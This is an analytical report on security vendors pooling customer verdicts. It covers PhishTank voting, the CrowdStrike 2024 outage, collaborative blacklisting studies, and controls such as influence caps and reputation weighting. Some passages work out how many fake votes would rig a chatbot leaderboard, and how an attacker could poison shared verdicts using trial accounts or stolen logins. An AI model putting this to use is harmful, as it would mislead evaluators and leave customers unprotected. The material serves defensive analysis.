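In public chatbot rankings, a small number of votes can matter when competitors are close. On a typical site, a visitor asks a question, reads answers from two unnamed chatbots and votes for the better one, and the site converts the votes into scores. On the Elo scale, which chess also uses, a chatbot 10 points ahead of another should win about 51.4% of comparisons between them.

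Suppose a chatbot has won 1,500 of 3,000 comparisons against opponents that are, on average, equally strong, and its nearest rival is 10 points ahead. An attacker could close the gap with about 89 false votes for the chatbot, which would raise its win rate to 51.4% (1,589 of 3,089). With 30,000 honest comparisons, the attacker would need about 890 false votes.

Hiding the names makes rigging slower, because the attacker has to recognise the chatbot from its answer and can't choose when it appears. If the site picks pairs at random from 100 chatbots, the target appears on average in one comparison out of 50, so 89 useful votes would take about 4,450 comparisons. The site may also discard suspicious votes, which would raise that number.

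A security vendor can't easily hide what its customers are voting on, because an analyst has to know which program triggered an alert. The criminal group can also run its program as often as it likes on its own computers, so it would not have to wait for the right alert.

### A few people cast most of PhishTank's votes

The closest security case is PhishTank, a website where anyone can report a suspected phishing site and vote on other people's reports. *Evaluating the Wisdom of Crowds in Assessing Phishing Websites* (Moore and Clayton, 2008) examined reports from February to September 2007, when 3,798 people took part and cast 881,511 votes. PhishTank's 25 moderators, fewer than 1% of participants, cast 74% of the votes.

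The number of votes per person followed a power law, meaning a few people voted vastly more than everyone else. Among people who cast at least 30 votes, the share who cast more than x was roughly (x ÷ 30)^−0.646, so about one in 20 cast more than 3,000. Moore and Clayton argue that this undermines the usual case for crowds, that many honest voters outweigh one bad one. Whoever controls a very active account can do far more damage than one person among 3,798 should be able to.

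They did not report anyone rigging PhishTank's votes, and its decisions were mostly accurate. They found 42 decisions that PhishTank later reversed. In 39 of these, voters had labelled a legitimate site as phishing, including eBay's main website, and in the other three they had cleared a real phishing site. Twelve of the 42 had been unanimous.

Inexperienced users made more mistakes. Other voters rejected 44% of reports from people who submitted only one, compared with 1.2% for the most active submitters. This is a good argument for weighting votes by experience, and PhishTank's developers told Moore and Clayton that they did so. But Moore and Clayton explain why an attacker could get around this and several other defences:

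| Defence | Why it falls short on PhishTank |
|---|---|
| Limit each user's votes | Would silence the most productive volunteers; an attacker can open more accounts |
| Count users only after enough correct votes | 97% of reports were genuine phishing, so voting "phishing" every time builds a good record |
| Ban users when more than 5% of their reports are wrong | Would exclude 44% of submitters and 5% of genuine reports |

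One criminal gang's sites accounted for 60% of all reports and had addresses that followed a recognisable pattern, so a program could easily have built a good record by voting on them. A rival criminal could have earned a reputation this way and later used it to clear their own sites, without protecting anyone else's.

Moore and Clayton also looked at 161 people who voted mostly on disputed reports. These people voted on the same reports nearly 90 times as often as chance would predict. The overlap could have been a sign of Sybil accounts, but Moore and Clayton thought it more likely that well-meaning people had made the same mistakes. A vendor that closed accounts for voting alike would risk punishing such people.

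A study of PhishTank, where users vote on whether reported sites are phishing, concluded that if the service suspected an attack on its voting, it might do best to count only the moderators' votes. Voting was also slow. In a four-week comparison with a company whose staff checked reports themselves, PhishTank received ordinary phishing reports slightly earlier on average but confirmed them about 16 hours later. A vendor that waited for several customers to agree would face a similar delay, during which a new threat could spread.

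### What concentrated voting means for a vendor

Grading of Microsoft's threat-detection agent was less concentrated than voting on PhishTank, but the ten most active organisations still gave, on average, nearly five times as many grades as the mean for all organisations. An attacker who stole one of those ten accounts would gain much more influence than one who opened a trial account, unless the vendor limited how much any one customer could contribute.

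The vendor would also have trouble recognising the theft from the number of verdicts alone, since a busy account is expected to give many. Changes in how the account graded rare programs would be more informative. Large accounts may deserve more weight because their analysts have more practice, so capping that weight would probably lose some good judgement while reducing the risk.

PhishTank's experience suggests that a vendor should not base a customer's reputation on easy cases. An account that called every alert in Microsoft's sample harmless would have been right 81% of the time. A vendor could instead score customers on alerts where honest analysts often disagree but the correct verdict later became clear, though there may be few of these.

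### Where the comparison breaks down

An attacker can create fake profiles on a film site for almost nothing. Getting ten paying tenants at a security vendor is much harder, even for a group like Nitrogen, though the difference is smaller if the vendor counts verdicts from free trials.

The attacker may also know less about other users. Lam and Riedl's strongest shills needed each film's average rating, which MovieLens displayed. A security customer can't normally see how the hospital grades its alerts, but SentinelOne shows analysts how other customers handled similar alerts, which might give an attacker a rough equivalent of those averages.

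The biggest difference is that a vendor can often check a security verdict, while nobody can prove a film rating wrong. If a sandbox shows a program stealing passwords, the vendor can reject any number of votes that call it harmless. But when the verdict depends on whether someone had permission, as in the alert about the engineering firm's contractor, the vendor has to rely on what customers report almost as much as a film site does.

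## How fast can a bad detection update spread?

A security vendor can send a mistake to millions of computers in little more than an hour. CrowdStrike did so on 19 July 2024, when a faulty file for Falcon, its EDR software, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Neither an attack nor customers' verdicts caused the error, so the outage is evidence only about the last step of contamination, in which a vendor delivers detection content (rules, signatures and model files) to its customers. The crashes also made the mistake easy to notice. If the file had instead made Falcon ignore a password-stealing program, the computers would have kept working and the mistake would have been harder to notice.

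### How the faulty file got through

Falcon's agent, called the sensor, receives detection content in two ways. Some, including the AI models that run on the computer, is built into each new version of the sensor. CrowdStrike tried new versions on its own computers and then with early adopters before offering them to everyone, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. The rest, called Rapid Response Content, consists of configuration files that CrowdStrike can send between versions so that Falcon recognises new attack techniques quickly. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), published five days after the outage, lists staged release of these files among its planned improvements.

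Version 7.11 of the sensor, released on 28 February 2024, added a template for detecting attacks that abuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. Engineers at CrowdStrike write rules by choosing what to look for in each of the template's fields, and CrowdStrike distributes them in a file called Channel File 291. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the template, which defined 21 fields, and the sensor, which supplied values for only 20. A rule that checked the 21st field would make the sensor read past the end of its list of values.

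On 19 July CrowdStrike released two new rules, and one of them checked the 21st field. Falcon runs partly in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, so the error crashed the whole computer. Four earlier checks had missed the problem:

| Check | Why it missed the problem |
|---|---|
| Automated tests while CrowdStrike was developing the template | All 12 test cases accepted any value in the 21st field, so the sensor never had to read it |
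| Stress test on 5 March | CrowdStrike designed the test rule to match any value |
| Four rules released to customers in March and April | These also accepted any value in the 21st field |
| Content Validator, software that checks new rules before release | It assumed that the sensor would supply all 21 values |

The fault was on customers' computers for 142 days before it caused trouble, like a backdoor in a poisoned model, although nobody had planted this one. CrowdStrike said it released the new rules partly because the four earlier ones had succeeded. But those rules had never used the 21st field, so their success was no evidence that that field worked.

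### 78 minutes to withdraw, ten days to repair

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. Only Windows computers that ran version 7.11 or later of its sensor and were online during those 78 minutes received it. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that 8.5 million devices were affected, less than 1% of all Windows machines, which is an average of about 109,000 a minute. Staying one version behind would not have protected a customer whose older version was also 7.11 or later.

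Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair the others. Geller (2026), a reporter at Cybersecurity Dive, wrote that the affected computers restarted endlessly or went into recovery mode. Microsoft had to publish instructions and scripts for repairing them by hand. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), more than 97% of Windows sensors were back online on 24 July and about 99% on 29 July. The number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so recovery was essentially complete after ten days.

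Cloudflare, which manages web traffic for other companies, had a similar failure in November 2025. After a small change, a file that its software uses to detect bots grew larger than expected, spread across its network and caused crashes. Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage* calls it the company's worst outage in six years. In both cases the software that read the file failed, but the vendor had not misjudged any threat.

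### What CrowdStrike and Microsoft changed

CrowdStrike corrected the number of fields and made the sensor check the length of its list before reading from it. It now tests every new rule, including those based on an existing template, and releases each one to a small group of computers first, then to larger groups called rings. At each stage it waits to see how the computers behave, and it can withdraw the rule. If the first group had contained 1% of the computers, the July mistake would have crashed about 85,000 instead of 8.5 million, as long as CrowdStrike noticed before widening the release.

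Customers can now choose where and when Falcon installs Rapid Response Content. Microsoft offers similar controls for Defender. In August 2024, Microsoft suggested updating critical servers less often and, as a last resort, returning a component to its previous working state. But a server that waits a week for updates also waits a week for new detections, and vendors send content between software versions so that detections arrive quickly.

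Microsoft now also sets rules for other security vendors through the Microsoft Virus Initiative, a programme for companies that make antivirus software for Windows. The 2025 version, described in Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), requires members to release product updates gradually through deployment rings, monitor the results and test how they would respond to an incident. CrowdStrike said it had met all the new standards, and SentinelOne said it had followed such practices for years.

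Outsiders can't easily judge how strict these rules are. A December 2025 copy of Microsoft's public membership criteria includes yearly certification by an independent testing laboratory and a non-disclosure agreement, but doesn't explain the rules on gradual updates. Microsoft's announcement doesn't give a size for the first ring or a minimum wait before the next one. Microsoft declined to answer even basic questions from Geller about the wider project.

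That project also aims to let security products do more of their work outside the kernel, where a fault is less likely to crash the computer. According to Microsoft's *What's next*, the platform for this became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026. Bitdefender and Sophos planned to support it by the end of that year, CrowdStrike in the first quarter of 2027 and SentinelOne in the first half. CrowdStrike described the platform as a way to "augment" its protection in the kernel, which suggests that Falcon will continue to run there too. Geller's sources expected products to run partly in the kernel and partly outside it, because software outside the kernel may react too slowly to a short-lived malicious program and is easier for malware to tamper with.

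Running security products outside the kernel would make crashes less severe but not make verdicts more accurate. ilsoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11* points out that such products can still apply the wrong rules.

### The lawsuits

Delta Air Lines, which says it cancelled more than 7,000 flights and lost about $500 million, sued CrowdStrike in Georgia in October 2024. A state judge let Delta pursue most of its case in May 2025. CrowdStrike has also sued Delta, and both cases were pending in June 2026, according to AJC's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026).

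Courts have so far rejected claims by two other groups. Shareholders accused CrowdStrike of concealing inadequate testing. A federal judge dismissed their case in January 2026 but allowed them to try to amend it (Newsmax, *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage*, 2026). In June 2025, the same judge dismissed a case by airline passengers because he found that the US Airline Deregulation Act overrode their claims. They lost an appeal and asked the full appeals court to reconsider. In September 2026, a passenger asked the US Supreme Court to hear his case (Curley, *Flyer Says Justices Must Hear CrowdStrike Tech-Outage Suit*, 2026).

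The shareholder ruling depended on whether CrowdStrike had misled investors, and the passenger ruling depended on aviation law. Neither settles what a vendor owes a customer harmed by its bad update, so Delta's case is more relevant to a hospital harmed by a contaminated verdict.

### Shared verdicts may bypass staged releases

A false verdict from one customer would probably not reach Falcon's users the way the July file did. Detection engineers write the rules in Rapid Response Content, so a hostile customer would first have to mislead an engineer. CrowdStrike's AI models are more exposed, because the company improves them with data from customers' computers and its own analysts' work. But the models that run on customers' computers come with new versions of the sensor, which CrowdStrike was already releasing in stages before the outage.

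Verdicts that a vendor keeps in its cloud can reach customers without a software update. For example, when Microsoft's TITAN changes the score of an internet address, Copilot can use the new score with no installation on the customer's computers. SentinelOne's Community Verdict may work the same way. A hospital that delays its software updates would still see the changed advice.

Microsoft's rules for vendors may not cover this route, since they concern updates to Windows computers. They also don't clearly apply to the WildFire signatures that Palo Alto Networks sends to firewalls. A vendor could still introduce changes to cloud verdicts gradually, for example by showing a new score to a few customers first, but the change might have no visible effect until those customers encountered the threat.

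### Wrong verdicts can last longer than crashes

The earlier cases of wrong verdicts can be roughly compared with the CrowdStrike outage. An attack caused the 2013 error at Microsoft, but the wrong detections reached customers the same way accidental ones would.

| Episode | Effect | Time until correction |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Computers crashed | 78 minutes to withdraw the file; ten days for about 99% of sensors to return |
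| Microsoft, 2013 | Antivirus software treated a printer installer and two other harmless programs as malware | Within eight hours |
| WildFire, 2026 | Some files received the wrong verdict | By 1 p.m. Pacific time the next day |
| Panda Security's test program, 2010 | Other companies' scanners flagged a harmless program | Still spreading after about eight weeks |

These figures don't all measure the same thing, and only the Microsoft case has a published account of how the vendor learned of the error. Customers' calls alerted Microsoft, and most of the delay came from diagnosing the problem.

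A false positive can also go uncorrected for a long time, as happened with Panda's program. Users of other antivirus products had little reason to run it or to complain when their scanner flagged it. A blocked printer installer affected far more people. The bookkeeping program in the earlier example would probably fall between the two, depending on how many of the vendor's customers used it.

### Loud and quiet failures

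The people affected by a crash know at once that something is wrong, but those affected by a wrongly cleared threat do not. CrowdStrike's root cause analysis lists crashes, sudden increases in false positives and poor performance as examples of problems that staged release should limit. All three are easy to notice. The list may not be complete, but it does not include missed threats.

Releasing an update to a small group first works well for catching obvious failures. If a vendor sends an update to 10,000 computers for a day and it crashes one in 100, about 100 computers will crash, and the vendor can stop the release.

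Now suppose the update causes no crashes but makes the software ignore the criminal group's password-stealing program. If the program reaches one computer in 100,000 each day, the chance that at least one of the 10,000 will meet it is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%

About nine times out of ten, no computer in the first group will encounter the program. Even if one does, the software will raise no alert, so the vendor will see the same data as if the program had never appeared. Once the update reaches 8.5 million computers, about 85 a day will encounter the program without an alert.

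The vendor could look for an unusual drop in alerts. If the first group's alerts about a well-known threat fell from the usual 50 a day to zero, something would clearly be wrong. But a new program has no normal number of alerts, so zero would look right. Running the update against a collection of known malware has the same weakness, because the collection would not include a program that customers have persuaded the vendor to consider harmless.

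The first group to receive an update may also differ from the target. According to CRN, David Weston, a Microsoft security executive, said rings help vendors avoid "false assumptions" about location, hardware and other factors. That works if the first group includes many kinds of computer. But a criminal group that attacks hospitals may never attack the vendor's offices or its early adopters, and a hospital that chooses late updates for its critical systems will not be in the first group.

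Waiting also helps less against quiet failures. A customer that delays a faulty update by a week can learn from other customers' crashes and avoid it. If the update makes the product miss a threat, a week may pass without a complaint, and the customer will install it believing that others have tested it.

A vendor can measure missed threats only if somebody examines what the software has cleared. Because analysts had already graded the alerts, Khanna and colleagues could count the ones their triage model wrongly cleared. If a live system had closed the same alerts automatically, nobody would have had a reason to grade them.

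Repair is also different. After a crash, each customer knows which computers need attention. If a vendor discovers that it has been ignoring a password-stealing program, correcting the verdict will restore the alerts, but the attackers will still have the passwords. The vendor would also have to search its stored records for computers that ran the program while it was considered harmless. Customers whose records the vendor had already deleted might never learn that they needed to change their passwords.

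## What do customers gain from pooling?

A vendor can send a correct warning to millions of computers in little more than an hour, as quickly as it can send a mistake. If the engineering firm meets a new password-stealing program in the morning, the vendor may be able to block it at the hospital by lunchtime. A few hours can matter a great deal. *Sharing cyber threat intelligence* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 54% of malware samples are active for only 24 hours.

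Advocates of pooling also argue that it helps vendors spot rare threats. A program that hits one customer in 5,000 looks like an oddity to each victim, but a vendor with 50,000 customers sees ten cases. They add that pooling may let small organisations that can't afford experienced analysts benefit from the judgement of large ones. *Sharing Is Caring* (Jesus, Bains and Chang) describes threat intelligence as reserved for large organisations and mostly produced by businesses with a commercial interest in keeping it to themselves.

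Daniel (2025) heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a non-profit through which vendors exchange threat information, and writes in *How Threat Sharing Hones Your Competitive Edge* that competition also discourages vendors from sharing with each other. Customers of a single vendor avoid this problem because the product shares for them.

Vendors publish little evidence of how much protection pooling adds. Palo Alto Networks' five-minute figure for WildFire is a marketing claim about the best case. *Federated Stream-Processing and Latency-Gated Response for Cross-Sector Threat Detection and Collaborative Containment* (2026) claims that its research prototype can isolate part of a network in under two seconds. Neither figure measures how many attacks customers avoided. The best independent evidence comes from organisations that pool their firewall logs.

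### Predicting tomorrow's attackers

The website DShield collects firewall logs from volunteers and publishes a blocklist of the internet addresses that attack most widely. A network can use this global list, or make a local list of the addresses that have attacked it most often. In *Highly Predictive Blacklisting*, Zhang, Porras and Ullrich (2008) compared both lists with a third kind, tailored to each contributor.

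The experiment used 720 million log entries from about 700 contributors. Each list contained 1,000 addresses drawn from five days of logs, and its score was the number of those addresses that appeared in the contributor's logs over the next five days. Across 11 repetitions, the global list, which pooled the logs and was the same for everyone, did no better than the local lists, which each used one organisation's own logs. Both averaged about 91,000 hits. The tailored lists averaged about 123,000 hits, or 35% more, although the paper's text gives the gain as 20–30%.

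Tailoring works by giving more weight to reports from contributors who have attackers in common:

weight = (shared attackers ÷ attackers A saw) × (shared attackers ÷ attackers B saw)

Suppose a clinic has seen ten attackers. Five of them have also attacked the hospital, which has seen 50 attackers, and five have attacked a bank that has seen 500. The hospital's weight is 5/50 × 5/10, or 0.05. The bank's is only 0.005, because it meets so many attackers that some overlap is unsurprising. The system then passes weights along the network, so an attack on a neighbour's neighbour also counts a little.

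The tailored lists also warned contributors earlier. Every address on the global list had already attacked more than 20 contributors, and almost a third had attacked more than 200. The tailored lists included addresses that had attacked few contributors. This supports the argument that early victims can protect the rest if the service can identify which contributors to warn.

Freudiger, De Cristofaro and Brito (2015), in *Controlled Data Sharing for Collaborative Predictive Blacklisting*, tested whether organisations could get the same benefit by sharing with a few chosen partners. They repeatedly picked 100 DShield contributors at random and let the 50 most promising of the 4,950 possible pairs share logs. When they chose the pairs with the most attackers in common, the number of correct predictions rose by 105% on average. When they chose pairs by two standard measures of statistical similarity,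 it rose by less than 40%, because those partners were often small and too alike to gain much from each other's logs.

The 105% gain applies only to organisations that had a partner, about 19 in each sample of 100. Counting the other 81 as unchanged brings the average gain down to about 20%. False positives rose by 4% when partners exchanged only records of attackers that both had met, and by 55% when they exchanged everything.

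### More hits, but more false alarms

Earlier work had mostly counted correct predictions and ignored wrong ones. In *On Collaborative Predictive Blacklisting*, Melis, Pyrgelis and De Cristofaro (2018) rebuilt two earlier systems and counted both kinds of prediction. The first system, from *Predictive Blacklisting as an Implicit Recommendation System* (2009), pools data centrally and uses the kind of method that recommends films. In the second, from Freudiger and colleagues, organisations share data in pairs. Melis and colleagues also tested sharing within clusters of similar organisations. They used 15 days of logs from 70 organisations at a time and predicted each day's attackers from the previous five days.

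| Who shares | Correct predictions, compared with no sharing | False positives, compared with no sharing | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | – | 26–28% |
| Everyone, through the central pool | Up to 99% more | 5- to 50-fold increase | At most 14% |
| All 70, but only about attackers they have in common | 50% more | 112% more | 25% |
| The most promising pairs | 13% more | 13% more | 28–29% |
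| Clusters of about six, only about attackers they have in common | 44% more | 31% more | 30% |

Sharing with a few similar organisations worked better than sharing with everyone, but its F1 score was only slightly higher than with no sharing. That result excludes about 60% of the organisations, which had no close enough match. When every organisation had to join a cluster, the best score was 27%.

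The F1 score may understate the benefit of sharing, though. Melis and colleagues counted a prediction as wrong if the address did not attack the next day, even if it was malicious but inactive. They also note that a listed address need not be blocked completely, since a firewall can slow its traffic or inspect it more closely. An organisation worried mainly about missed attacks would care more about the share of attackers predicted, which rose from 59% without sharing to as much as 77% with sharing in clusters.

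The studies provide little evidence about the smallest organisations, which supposedly need pooling most. Zhang and colleagues could make tailored lists for only 41% of DShield's contributors, because the others had reported too little or had too little in common with any other contributor. Melis and colleagues left out the least active contributors in their sample, and Freudiger and colleagues removed those with hardly any reports.

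### Seeing what one organisation can't

Later work further supports the argument about rare threats. In *Federated Intrusion Detection System Based on Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2025), 212 simulated participants trained a detector by federated learning. Only nine had any attacks in their records, yet the shared model could detect attacks. More rounds of federated training made the model worse. *PROTEAN* (2025) also reports gains on attack types that were rare or absent in a participant's own data, in tests with ten participants.

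Public threat feeds show that pooling can widen a customer's coverage, but that shared data can arrive late. Jin and colleagues collected about 6 million records that ten sources shared between 2014 and 2023. Only 4% of the records were duplicates across providers, so a customer relying on one source would have missed most of what the others reported. About 72% of malicious web addresses appeared in the feeds no later than on VirusTotal. Malware signatures took much longer to appear, which is a serious weakness if half of all samples disappear within a day.

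A pool can also lose its most valuable contributions by checking them too strictly. Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022), in *Helping hands*, studied the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a volunteer group with more than 4,000 members. The coalition checked domains against VirusTotal before adding them to its blocklist. This kept false positives low but excluded many of the members' own discoveries, so the list mostly repeated what the industry already had. At most 3.6% of the list concerned COVID-19. Only 25% of those domains were already known to existing services when the coalition listed them, compared with 58% for the whole list.

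Pooled verdicts also help measure a product. The 208 organisations that graded Microsoft's threat-detection agent gave about five grades each, too few for any one of them to judge it. Together, the grades put its precision at 80.1%, according to Freitas and Gharib, with lower precision on alerts about how intruders first get in (72.9%) than on alerts about what they do afterwards (81.0%). These are Microsoft's own figures. A hostile customer could distort them, but that would not by itself suppress anyone's alert.

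### Shared defences can fail together

In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued that the dominance of Microsoft's products put everyone's security at risk, because a flaw in software that most people use exposes most people at once. Route Fifty's *Microsoft and cotton* (2003) reports their comparison with cotton growers, who introduced new strains to fight the boll weevil. Geer and colleagues also wanted governments to treat competition policy as part of security policy, according to the digital rights group EDRi.

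The report was controversial, partly because the industry association that published it had been campaigning against Microsoft. Udell (2003), in *Monoculture on the Potomac*, agreed that the monoculture was a risk but found the paper "strangely unsatisfactory". A more practical response was to keep the common product but make its copies differ. In 2006 Microsoft announced that Windows Vista would scramble its code to make attacks harder to repeat. Geer, who had lost his job after the report, regarded this as "total vindication", according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

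The monoculture argument applies to pooled detection, since an attacker who changes one shared verdict may get past every customer's defences. The CrowdStrike outage showed that an accident can have a similar reach. But the argument is a weaker reason to leave a pool than to leave Windows, because a company that leaves a pool loses the other customers' warnings, while one that leaves Windows can use another operating system. Buying from a second vendor would help only if that vendor reached its own verdicts, which antivirus companies often did not.

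Tailored lists resemble Microsoft's solution in that each customer gets a different version of the shared product. Zhang and colleagues note that a false entry in a global list reaches everyone who uses it, while an attacker would have to target the users of tailored lists one by one. An attacker would also struggle to keep a malicious address off a particular list, because any contributor similar to the target could report it. They still call data poisoning a fundamental threat to any pool of volunteers.

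### How the benefit compares with the risk

An invented example can show which assumptions matter. Suppose a vendor has 10,000 customers and 200 new threats appear each year. Each threat reaches 11 customers. The first gets no help from the pool, but pooling protects half of the other ten in time:

incidents prevented = 200 × 10 × 0.5 = 1,000 a year

Now suppose that, on average once in ten years, an attacker persuades the vendor that a dangerous program is harmless. As a result, 500 customers suffer an incident that their software would otherwise have stopped:

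incidents caused = 0.1 × 500 = 50 a year

If all incidents are equally harmful, pooling prevents 20 times as many as it causes. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Harm prevented per year | Harm caused per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 50 |
| Pooling protects a tenth of later victims in time | 200 | 50 |
| Simultaneous incidents do ten times as much harm each | 1,000 | 500 |
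| Attackers succeed twice a year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The false verdict harms all 10,000 customers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Only 2% of the benefit depends on unchecked verdicts | 20 | 50 |

The third row reflects the monoculture argument. When hospitals fail together, they can't send patients to each other as they could if they failed one at a time. Pooling still has a net benefit in that row, and only a 20-fold increase in the number of successful attacks or in their reach would cancel it.

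The last row reverses the result because it counts only the additional protection from verdicts that the vendor accepts unchecked. This is the fair comparison because the risk in the example comes only from those verdicts. The vendor could still collect files from all its customers and run them in its own sandbox, which preserves much of the benefit of pooling without relying on any customer's verdict. In this example, accepting unchecked verdicts is worthwhile only if they account for more than 5% of the total benefit.

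None of the vendors discussed above has published that share. Liu and Wang found that other organisations' grades were a poor guide, which suggests that the share may be small for analysts' grades, although the indicators they studied were simple. Unchecked verdicts should be most useful where the vendor can't check for itself, as with the contractor's visit, but another company's verdict is also least likely to apply in those cases. The example leaves out false alarms, which would add to the harm weighed against these gains.

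### Smaller pools and local overrides

A vendor could limit the damage from a false verdict by pooling only within a sector or region, as Microsoft does by region for Guided Response. Suppose the vendor in the example divides its customers into 20 pools of 500. If a threat's 11 victims are scattered at random, they will fall into about

20 × (1 − 0.95^11) ≈ 8.6

different pools. Each pool's first victim gets no warning, so only about 2.4 later victims could benefit, instead of ten. But if all 11 are hospitals and the hospitals share a pool, all ten later victims could still benefit.

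Sector pools therefore work best against threats that target a sector. They are less useful against contamination, because a criminal group that targets hospitals could join the hospitals' pool, where its verdicts would count for more than in a pool of 10,000 customers.

Privacy law sometimes leads to a similar arrangement. In *Entente* (2025), an organisation's branches can't send raw logs across borders, so they train a shared detector by federated learning. If all the members belong to one organisation, an outsider would have to break into a branch to contribute anything.

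A local override lets the customer make the final decision. Freudiger and colleagues treat the shared prediction as a watchlist, which each organisation feeds into a separate process for deciding whether to block an address. Overrides work well against false alarms, since an accountant's IT team can unblock the bookkeeping program without waiting for the vendor. They don't help if the shared verdict suppresses the alert. The hospital's software would have to raise its own alerts even for programs the pool has marked harmless, and its analysts would have to accept the extra work. A vendor could instead pool only malicious verdicts, so that one customer's verdict could never clear a program for another.

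## Which controls limit one customer's influence on everyone else?

A vendor that pools only malicious verdicts loses what its customers know about false alarms. Other controls keep both malicious and benign verdicts but limit how much one customer can change the shared result. The simplest of these change only how the vendor counts verdicts.

### Counting verdicts, tenants or reputations

Suppose a vendor shows its customers what share of the verdicts on similar alerts were benign. Twelve honest tenants have each given five verdicts on the criminal group's password-stealing program. Nine call it malicious, and three mistake it for a legitimate tool and call it benign, so the benign share is 25%. The criminal group then opens 15 trial tenants, and each gives 20 benign verdicts.

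| What the vendor counts | Benign | Malicious | Benign share | Trial tenants needed for a benign majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every verdict | 15 + 300 = 315 | 45 | 87.5% | 2 |
| One vote per tenant | 3 + 15 = 18 | 9 | 67% | 7 |
| One vote per tenant, but a tenth of a vote for trial tenants | 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 | 9 | 33% | 61 |

One vote per tenant is an influence cap, a limit on how far one tenant's input can move a shared result. It is easy to add to a service that looks up past verdicts. If a tenant has graded similar alerts both ways, the vendor can split its vote. A vendor that trains a model can get a similar effect by dividing the weight of each grade by the number of grades the tenant has given for that kind of alert. The per-pattern cap in Guided Response doesn't limit each tenant's influence this way. Weighting tenants equally loses some information, since a tenant that has examined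 500 alerts of one kind counts no more than a tenant that has examined one.

Giving trial tenants a tenth of a vote is a crude form of reputation weighting, which counts a tenant's verdicts more or less according to its record. It makes the attack harder, but a patient group may still be able to open 61 free trials. The vendor could also cap the trial tenants' combined weight. With a cap of a tenth of the established tenants' total weight, no number of trials could raise the benign share above 32%.

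Now suppose the hospital is the only honest customer that has seen the program, and it correctly labels it malicious. The criminal group uses an analyst's login stolen from a reputable company, which also has a full vote, to label the program benign. The benign share is then 50%, and a second stolen account would raise it to 67%. Weighting votes by track record can't help, because both customers have good records. When 12 honest customers had seen the program, one stolen account would have raised the weighted benign share only from 33% to 38%.

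### Waiting for independent customers

A vendor could withhold a shared verdict until enough customers have contributed. With a minimum of five, the hospital's analyst would see no shared verdict on the program and would have to judge the alert herself, which is safer than seeing a tie that a thief produced.

CrowdSec uses a much higher minimum. Its open-source software detects attacks in customers' server logs and reports the attacking internet addresses to a pool, which the company uses to make blocklists. CrowdSec says it counts only installations with at least six months of accurate reports, and lists an address only after 50 or more of them, spread across many networks, have reported it. The number depends on the type of attack. The trial accounts that Huntress and Elastic shut down both lasted far less than six months. CrowdSec also claims that its blocklists have no false positives,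 but doesn't publish a test of this.

Requiring a minimum number of victims delays the first warning. In the earlier example, each new threat reached 11 customers, so a warning from the first victim could help up to ten others. If the vendor waited for five victims, it could help at most six. If it waited for 50, it would never warn anyone. A minimum suits CrowdSec's blocklists better than it would suit the hospital, because an address that scans the whole internet quickly reaches 50 servers. CrowdSec deliberately leaves out attackers who hit one or two machines and then vanish, because it considers them dangerous to those users but irrelevant to the rest.

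The minimum also fails if the tenants aren't independent. One decision by a service provider can appear in 28 tenants, and a criminal group can open 15. Vendors could give one vote to each group of tenants that share an administrator, a payment method or suspiciously similar registration details. This would sometimes group honest customers who use the same provider, but the group would still get a vote.

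Customers' verdicts can also become less independent when customers see each other's answers. PhishTank hid a report's running tally from each user until they had voted, which Moore and Clayton say helps prevent early opinions from influencing later ones. SentinelOne's Community Verdict exists to show what others decided, so the company would instead have to give less weight to verdicts that followed the feature's advice.

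### Trust that reporters have to earn

*Fighting Spam with Reputation Systems* (Prakash and O'Donnell, 2005) describes the reputation weighting that Cloudmark, an anti-spam company, used in its commercial service. When a user marked a message as spam, the software sent Cloudmark a fingerprint of it, a string of 14 to 20 bytes that stays the same if the spammer makes small changes to the message. Cloudmark blocked matching messages for everyone only after several trusted users had reported the fingerprint.

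An undated company paper, Cloudmark's *Reputation Based Approach for Efficient Filtration of Spam*, explains how users became trusted. The system started with a few hand-picked trusted users. Everyone else began with a trust level of zero and gained a little when they were among the first to make a report that trusted users then confirmed. Users lost more trust by disagreeing with the trusted majority than they gained by agreeing with it. Reports of "not spam" also counted, and enough of them from trusted users would unblock a message within seconds.

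According to the paper, attackers most commonly tried to unblock their own mailings before sending them widely. They first had to earn trust by reporting other people's spam accurately for a long time, and would then lose it quickly once other users disagreed with them. Cloudmark gives no figures for how often such attacks succeeded. It says its actual formula differs from the published one to make attacks harder.

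Cloudmark also found that trusted users sometimes disagreed for good reasons, typically about newsletters that some people wanted and others didn't. It labelled the fingerprints of such messages "contested" and left the decision to each recipient's criteria. A security vendor could do the same for the remote-control program that the engineering firm's contractor used. The law firm's analyst would learn that customers disagree about such alerts, which is more accurate than "malicious" or "benign". But a "contested" label may be enough for an attacker if customers' software does nothing in response, and making a verdict contested takes fewer trusted accounts than reversing it.

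Zheleva, Kołcz and Getoor (2009), in *Trusting Spam Reporters*, tested a similar system on 30 days of spam reports from a large email provider. Trust runs from 0 to 1 and changes as follows:

after a reward: new trust = old trust + α × (1 − old trust)

after a wrong "not spam" report: new trust = old trust − β × old trust

A user can earn at most one reward per period, such as a day, but loses trust for every wrong report. If the reward rate α is 0.1, the penalty rate β is 0.9 and the system trusts anyone above 0.9, a new user needs at least 22 days to become trusted. One wrong report then cuts their trust from 0.9 to 0.09, and regaining it takes another 21 days.

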